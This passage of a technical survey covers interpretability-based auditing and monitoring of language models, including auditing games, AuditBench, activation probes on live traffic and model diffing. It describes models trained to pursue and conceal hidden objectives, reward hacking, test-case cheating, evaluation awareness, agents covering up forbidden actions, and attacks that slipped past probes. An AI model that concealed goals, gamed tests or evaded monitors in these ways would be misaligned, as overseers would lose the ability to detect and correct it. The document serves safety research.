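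A prompt edit can directly measure the effect, which the internal measure does not establish. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that adding one line saying a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so the white-box share rose by 8 points between these two versions while the effect of the added line grew from 4 points to 27. The result is tentative because it comes from one artificial task with an unusually blunt hint.

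Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. That caution is justified, given what the NLA missed on the blackmail test.

### Recording what went untested

An audit record should show other investigators where the audit could have missed a problem. For each NLA reading, it should give the layer, the tokens, how the auditor chose them and how many descriptions the verbalizer wrote. The choice of layer can determine whether a reading reveals the problem. On a model organism with a hidden motive, descriptions from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, but those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits and not the motive.

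The record should also include the hypotheses that failed and those nobody tested. The entry for the arithmetic case might state that attribution graphs supported the precomputed answer, that the evidence against planned deception came only from NLA descriptions, and that the auditors examined this mechanism in one transcript. A reader could then accept the explanation of the number without treating the question of intent as settled.

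An NLA's descriptions may leave out some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted trigger that it responds to but can't put into words. An NLA might miss the trigger even if a probe could detect it, so an audit that relied only on NLAs should state that it didn't search for such triggers by other means.

The developer should also disclose whether NLA readings have influenced the model's training. During NLA training the studied model stays frozen, so it cannot adapt to the tool. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that this protection would disappear if a developer rewarded a model for activations that produce harmless descriptions. The model could then learn to produce such activations while keeping the harmful behaviour, and later audits with the same tool would give overly favourable results.

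## How much internal tools add to an audit

An NLA seemed to help with the Russian replies and the ignored tool result, but successes alone can't show how often a tool fails. In a real audit, nobody has the right answers to check against. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model organism, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and compare how often the auditor finds it with and without a tool. The auditor can be a team of people, who can do the audit only once, or a language-model agent that repeats it hundreds of times.

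### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. The objective was to please reward models, which score answers during training to approximate human judgements.

The researchers wrote documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 errors in reward models. According to the study, for example, recipes scored higher if they contained chocolate, and answers scored lower if they recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a model on these documents, then trained it further to exploit 47 of the errors and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors described in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective, because 47 separate habits wouldn't have spread to errors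 it hadn't been trained to exploit.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAEs and prefilled replies, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
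| 4 | Text only | Didn't find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The hours include only time when someone was working. An auditor prefills a reply by writing its opening words and letting the model continue. Team 3 prefilled a fake private notepad that began "I should remember not to mention", and some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study.

Team 4 had neither the weights nor the training data. The data probably mattered more, because Team 3 had the weights but never used them. Team 4 could in principle have won, since the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who asked about it by name. But the team had no data to rule out other explanations, and it identified less than 15% of the model's related habits.

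Team 1's time of 90 minutes makes SAEs look better than they should. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member in New York found the documents before most of the others, who were in California, were awake. The organisers then made that person Team 1 and the rest Team 2. Team 1 is therefore the fastest member of a larger group, picked after the result was known. Team 2 needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so neither comparison is strong evidence about the tools.

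### A cheap search finds the same documents

Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features most active on it. The researcher went through almost 200 features before reaching one for errors in reward models, then used the training texts that most activated it to find the fictitious documents. These made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data.

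Marks and colleagues later typed the same sentence into a semantic search that ranked the training texts with a small, unrelated embedding model. The 20th result was one of the documents. The search had no access to the audited model, so it can't have extracted anything hidden inside that model. Like the search, the SAE may have been matching a sentence about misbehaving AI to other texts on that topic.

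SAEs also worked from starting points where the search failed. One was a transcript in which the model added chocolate to a recipe. Another was the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. On that token, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time, few enough for a person to read through easily, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. However, the researchers thought of examining that token only after noticing such a feature there, so a blind auditor might not have tried it.

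### Auditing the same model with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, which they chose because it didn't know about the 2025 paper. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the fictitious documents. An agent won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

Anthropic reports that when agents had no training data to search, those with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time and those without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it.

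| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| All stages of training | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining only | No gain over plain search | No reliable gain |

Agents did better with the pretraining data alone than with all the data. When they also had data from later training stages, they mostly searched there, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to come from fine-tuning. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. For a developer who has the training data, telling agents to search every stage takes almost no effort and might therefore help as much as an NLA.

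NLAs didn't help predict the effects of prompt edits, but the result without training data is the best evidence so far that an NLA can add something to an audit. Even so, at a 13% success rate, five independent audits would include at least one success only about half the time, and the auditor would still have to recognise the successful report among the failed ones. The NLA mostly helped the agents connect an odd habit they had already seen to its cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

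The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model errors, a hint that a real auditor wouldn't have. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the old rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, and they settled the rules before grading all the runs, but they had also developed the NLA.

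The source of the NLA's information is also unclear. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the fictitious documents, so the details of the Oxford study could have come from the verbalizer's own weights when the activation only related to chocolate. An auditor would still find out something true about what the model learned in training, but not necessarily what caused that particular reply.

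### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Results from one model may depend on that model's quirks. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to show each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. Before any training in concealment, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on corrected answers or KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and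 1% respectively.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one more tool. It audited every model 16 times per configuration, so each overall success rate comes from 896 audits. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous, because a developer who received one real problem and nine false ones would have a lot of checking to do.

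| What the agent had | Success on all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Neither method needs the model's activations. The gain came from a second language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

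The agent found the model's special treatment of Anthropic staff through user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation. Some of the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. With user sampling, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, but it rarely did so with chat alone. No white-box tool helped to find it.

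Much of text completion's lead comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own bad behaviour will sometimes reproduce one when asked to continue a text, but there may be no such documents to reproduce for a behaviour that nobody planted.

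The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The table compares their average with chat alone.

| Planted with | Concealment | Change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

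Even the gain in the top row is uncertain, because each group has only one model per behaviour and a single behaviour can change the average substantially. In that group, the agent identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. This adds 5.8 points to the oracle's average over the 14 models. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 audits with SAEs, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion with generated prompts. The researchers had also used the model with this behaviour to develop their tools, so it is a favourable case.

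No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, conversation-trained models with KTO. The black-box tools therefore have a clear lead only on models trained on documents.

The comparison may still understate how much tools that read activations can help. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools all used the same 50 generic prompts, which might not cover the topic that triggers a behaviour, whereas the generated prompts could follow hints from the agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents ran the NLA on replies that had already shown something odd. AuditBench didn't include NLAs, but letting the agent choose which text to read activations from would test the other tools more fairly too.

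### When the agent has the evidence but misses the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave each tool's output to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked the judge whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest three causes.

Agents often make poor use of the tools they are given. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the audited model's response, they often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway.

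Tools can also distract the auditing agent. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own. Half of these agents asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised.

The hardest step is turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a strong hint if you already know how the model cheated, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Many features look relevant in hindsight, which is also a reason to distrust tests that show a tool's output only to a judge who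 already knows the answer.

Activation oracles add another difficulty because the agent has to ask a good question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks. Such fabrications are harder to spot because the oracle can use details in the question to produce a plausible explanation.

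Some of this gap is due to the agent, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study came out. Stronger models may use the same tools better. An auditor can also work around the gap by having software run the tool on a fixed set of inputs, and by having one agent work without seeing the tool's output. Given transcripts from Petri, agents noticed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but their detection of a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. One agent with the transcripts and another without them would have a good chance of catching both.

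### How the planting method changes the result

AuditBench's four groups of models differ in how strongly they show their behaviours as well as in how they were trained, so some might be easier to catch. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters to have three harmless habits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each habit and removed most of the difference in strength by adjusting the training until the models showed the habit about equally often.

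The tools' success still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one habit to another. The most realistic method altered part of the preference data in a model's original training instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. Activation oracles and steering got their lowest or second-lowest scores with this method in almost every comparison.

The researchers also trained 96 models to imitate the original models' answers, using a different base model each time. Activation oracles revealed the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the imitators. One possible reason is that the unnatural style of the usual training data also affects the activations, while imitators learn the habit without that style.

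The study shows that a success rate on one kind of model organism is a poor guide to the success rate on another. Shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the scores, so chance in training doesn't explain the differences. The study isn't a fair comparison of white-box and black-box tools, because its only text-based check was a language model reading ordinary answers to unrelated prompts, and the researchers left out of the main results a set of models whose habit this check could often detect.

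Another problem is that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026, *How to Train Your Model Organism*). Two of the cake models gave false baking advice equally often, about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. An auditor's success with a damaged model might not carry over to a working one.

They recommend comparing each organism with the original model on general knowledge, chat quality, the style of its written reasoning and its activations. To repair some of the damage, they average the two models' weights:

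$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one example, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the planted behaviour just as common and restored some of the model's lost abilities. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour became too rare.

Whether tools work worse on more realistic organisms may depend on how realism is judged. Szablewski and colleagues judge it by how a habit got into the model, while Wang and colleagues judge it by what the training left intact. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

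Wang and colleagues then audited 163 organisms with a planted medical bias, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools they tried helped find the racial bias, but on the age bias, steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The link with realism also changed direction, as the Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality. These are only correlations, but they rule out a simple correction for predicting results on a real model from a score on organisms.

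The best predictor of audit success without white-box tools was how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79), so it makes sense to read that reasoning before setting up anything else.

### From planted behaviours to real incidents

Somebody chose the behaviour in each of these models and, in most cases, added it with a short, concentrated round of training. A behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may have many small causes and no single explanation for an auditor to find. The white-box tools in the Lottery study also generally did best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the behaviour, and developers often have no such version of a new model.

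Anthropic's interpretability team is nevertheless turning towards real cases. In its December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey writes that the team, like Google DeepMind's a year earlier, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. Anthropic's team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is the need to explain why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

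According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Editing the prompt can often answer the second question. The first is closer to the hidden motive in the 2025 game, so it is a better use for an NLA. The team's change of direction shows that Anthropic expects the tools to help, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

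A developer could measure how much an internal tool adds by giving each incident to two investigators, only one of whom has the tool. Both would record their answers before anyone confirms the cause by retraining the model or finding the faulty data. This would reveal a large benefit fairly quickly, but detecting a rise as small as AuditBench's 6.7 points would take about 850 incidents for each investigator, so planted behaviours will remain the only practical way to measure small improvements.

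## Monitoring a deployed model and comparing its versions

An audit usually examines a limited set of transcripts from one version of a model. After deployment, there are far too many transcripts for people to read, nearly all are harmless, and the developer may soon replace the model with a new version. One Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Probes suit monitoring because they can score every request and answer with little extra computation.

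### Building a probe for live traffic

Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work, which went roughly as follows:

1. Collect labelled prompts. The harmless ones should include lookalikes, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, or the probe may learn to flag any mention of hacking.
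2. Run the prompts through the model that the probe will monitor, and save every token's activation at one middle layer.
3. Choose a way to pool the token scores into one score per prompt.
4. Train the probe from 100 random starting points and keep the one that does best on separate validation prompts.
5. Set the threshold on the validation prompts. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

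The simplest way to pool token scores is to average them, $s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j w\cdot h_j$, but this fails on long prompts. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 3.5 in a 100-token prompt and about −0.96 in a 10,000-token prompt, so a threshold of zero would catch the request only in the shorter prompt.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers' preferred design takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest window:

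$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $a_j$ is a learned weight. The table compares this probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text.

| | Average | Attention over whole prompt | Best ten-token window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
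| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The new design largely solves the problem with long prompts, even though its training data contains none. Training an older design on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe still misses about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash does.

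One variant of Kramár and colleagues' probe has an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Given the wide error bars, "comparable" is a fairer description of its performance than their claim that it outperforms all the language models they tested.

### Following a long session

When a model works as an agent, harm can begin halfway through a session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that carries a small memory from token to token and updates its score at each one. To produce training data, a language model split conversations into over a million chunks and labelled each one. Because each chunk has its own label, a refusal can be labelled harmless even when it follows a harmful request.

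With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The probe had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt per chunk.

The probe's lead shrank or disappeared on other data. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions instead of running continuously. On single requests from a public test set, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe also flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, compared with 2.9% for Kimi K3.

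Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks that another company's automated attacker had found. The estimated share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got past the probe for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could practise against it would probably find more such attacks.

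Probes may also detect behaviour that isn't evident in a model's text. Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, reports that its probes for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score on a task) caught cases that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning. The importance of this result depends on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire includes reproducing a remembered solution, and it found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks.

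### The cost of running a probe

Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters, so it adds roughly 700,000 operations per token to the monitored model's computation. A separate eight-billion-parameter model would need about 16 billion, or 23,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that even simple linear probes can match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

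Running a probe on live traffic slows a model more than the probe's added calculations alone would account for. Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users on four shared GPUs, this cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss in output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

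*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that runs probes in two ways. An inline probe can stop an answer while the model is writing it, while a background probe only records its scores and doesn't delay the user. Serving software processes many users' requests in one batch, so waiting for an inline probe can hold up all of them. The developer must also decide whether to stop or continue the answer if the probe takes too long.

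Khatri also describes how, in some models served this way, the obvious place to read the residual stream holds the output of the feed-forward layer instead. A probe trained on the residual stream would still produce scores, but from the wrong numbers, so the error would be easy to miss. Before launch, the developer should run the same prompts through both the training software and the live software and compare the activations.

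### Screening with a probe, then a larger model

In this invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. A larger model that reads the text also catches 90% of the harmful requests, whether or not the probe flagged them. It wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless requests, but 2% of those the probe flagged, because these tend to resemble attacks. Each review costs one cent.

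| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right | Daily cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | – |
| Larger model alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | $10,000 |
| Probe, then larger model | 81 | 200 | 28.8% | $101 |

The combination costs about 1% as much as reviewing everything and gives people far fewer false alarms to check. It catches nine fewer harmful requests because the larger model doesn't review requests the probe misses. The developer can catch most of these by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe then caught 98% of harmful requests and flagged 5% of harmless ones, the reviews would cost about $501 a day and the system would catch about 88 harmful requests.

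Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. Accepting high scores automatically saves money but leaves the probe's high-scoring mistakes unchecked.

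Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). OpenAI has a similar system for misbehaviour by its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

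### Do SAE features make better probes?

A probe can use SAE features instead of raw activations, and the features' labels may help explain why the probe flagged an input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes are also more accurate. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to raw activations.

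The researchers used validation data to choose a method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have given SAE probes extra chances to score well by luck. With enough balanced data, the researchers selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no average gain when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

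SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language. One reason may be that the probes relied on irrelevant features. In a task to recognise the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one labelled as objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on altered inputs by 0.024.

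These tests use only the last token. Pooling SAE features over the whole text looked more promising, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the apparent advantage shrank once Kantamneni and colleagues added attention pooling to the ordinary probes.

Newer SAEs haven't changed the result much. Those in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) did only marginally better than older ones on the same 113 tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used synthetic activations whose true features were known. Ordinary probes recovered those features with an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes were trained on labels and SAEs aren't, so this favors probes when labels exist but doesn't show that SAEs are useless without them.

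However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations when little computation was available for each answer. A developer that already has an SAE can compare both kinds of probe on its own data.

SAE features are more useful when someone has to read the detection rule. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built detectors from short logical rules that combine fewer than four features on average. Across 24 tasks, these detectors were 80.5% accurate, only 1.2 percentage points below probes that used all 16,000 features.

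### Comparing two versions

Like the detectors of unsupported answers, a probe may need retraining and a new threshold when the model changes. The developer also needs to know what else has changed, including behaviour that no existing probe is trained to detect.

The easiest way to start comparing two models is with the text they produce. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give both models the same prompts, then pass the answers through a third model that has an SAE. For each SAE feature, they calculate the difference between the shares of the two models' answers that contain it. This method doesn't need access to the internals of the two models, so it works on closed ones.

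One comparison used an SAE method to find differences between the answers of Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, a fine-tuned version that also handles images. The main difference was that LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "everybody" or "nobody" more often, by 8.6 percentage points. The SAE method used about 700,000 tokens, while two methods that asked a language model to find the differences used 1.3 and 1.7 million. Like any comparison of answers, the SAE method can miss changes that the chosen prompts don't bring out.

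With both sets of weights, an investigator can run identical text through the two versions and average the difference in their activations:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{new}}(x) - h^{\text{old}}(x)\right)$$

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, using the first few tokens of random text. When they added the difference to the fine-tuned models' activations, the models wrote text resembling their fine-tuning data, even though the input was unrelated to that data. An agent with access to these results identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than agents that could only prompt the models.

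Minder and colleagues suspect that the strong trace came from the models overfitting to their narrow fine-tuning data. It largely disappeared when they mixed pretraining text into that data. An ordinary update covers many subjects, so its activation difference may be much harder to interpret.

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both versions at once. It gives each feature one strength, $z_i$, but a separate direction in each model, $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$. The standard training loss is

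$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\{\text{old},\,\text{new}\}} \Big\lVert h^m - \sum_i z_i d_i^m \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert\right)$$

The penalty can make it look as if training added a concept that the old model already had, by shrinking the feature's direction in the old model to almost no length. Suppose a single feature has its strength fixed at 1, and its concept contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activation. The length $n$ that minimises $(a-n)^2 + \lambda n$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept that contributes 1 in the new model and 0.15 in the old model gets a length of 0.8 in the new model and zero in the old one, where it seems to be missing.

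In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder and colleagues found that many features that seemed new in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were artefacts of this kind. In other cases, the crosscoder had split a shared concept into separate features for the two models. The researchers checked each feature by measuring how strongly it was present in the base model's activations. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features removed much of the problem. The remaining chat-specific features included several for refusing requests and one for false information.

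### What an outside auditor can do

| Access | What it allows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| API | Testing behaviour, editing prompts, comparing the answers of different versions | Activations, training data, other users' traffic |
| Open weights | All of that, plus probes, SAEs and steering; activation differences if both versions are open | Training data, the developer's monitors and traffic |
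| Supervised access to closed weights | Whatever the agreement covers, which could include activations, logs and monitors | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Governments already test models they did not develop. The British and American AI testing institutes jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testing a model's capabilities requires only its inputs and outputs. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days of the model's release, which would let any auditor with enough hardware study its activations too.

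Internal records can be valuable even without activations. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated with access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to read the transcripts and spent about $400,000 in API credits. An agreement that grants access to logs therefore also needs to provide enough computation to analyse them.

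In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The pilot's rules cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said OpenAI would grant, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

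In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Apollo researchers monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose specific claims for such assessors to test, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect an agent running without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted.

Reading a random sample of traffic can't establish the second of these claims. If an auditor reads 3,000 random requests that the monitor passed and finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. In the two-stage example, that would allow roughly 1,000 missed requests a day, when the system actually misses 19. The auditor would learn more by planting simulated attacks in the traffic and counting how many the monitor catches, but this requires the developer's cooperation.

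## Inspecting a dataset before training on it

Monitoring catches bad behaviour after a model has learned it, but developers can look for some of it earlier, in the data they are about to train on. For instance, the malformed examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies were in the data before training began.

Most of this work deals with preference data, which is made up of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a reviewer preferred. Suppose the shop's staff choose between two draft replies to each of 10,000 customer messages. Training on their choices reinforces any trait that is consistently more common in the chosen drafts than in the rejected ones. If staff prefer replies that look well researched, and those drafts often contain invented links, the assistant may learn to invent links.

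### Comparing the chosen and rejected answers

1. Run every answer through a model that has an SAE, and record which features fire on each token. This can be a different model from the one that will be trained.
2. Reduce each answer to one number per feature, such as its highest value or the share of tokens on which it fires.
3. Compare each feature in the chosen and rejected answers. The same comparison works for an old and a new version of a dataset.
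4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, allowing for the number of features tested.
5. Read the pairs that show the largest differences, because the feature's label may be wrong.

A difference in answer length can easily produce a false result in step 4. Suppose the chosen replies have 200 tokens, the rejected ones have 150, and a feature fires at random on 0.2% of tokens. It will appear at least once in about 33% of the chosen replies and 26% of the rejected ones. With 10,000 pairs, that gap is more than ten standard errors, so it would remain significant even after correcting for tests on 65,000 features. The analysis therefore has to control for length.

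### Finding unexpected combinations

Jiang and colleagues, whose method for comparing two models' answers also works on datasets, used Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features. They also looked for features that occur together more often than chance would predict. If $p(i)$ is the share of texts containing feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share containing both $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

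The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always appear together. The researchers kept high-scoring pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, because features with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", are expected to appear together.

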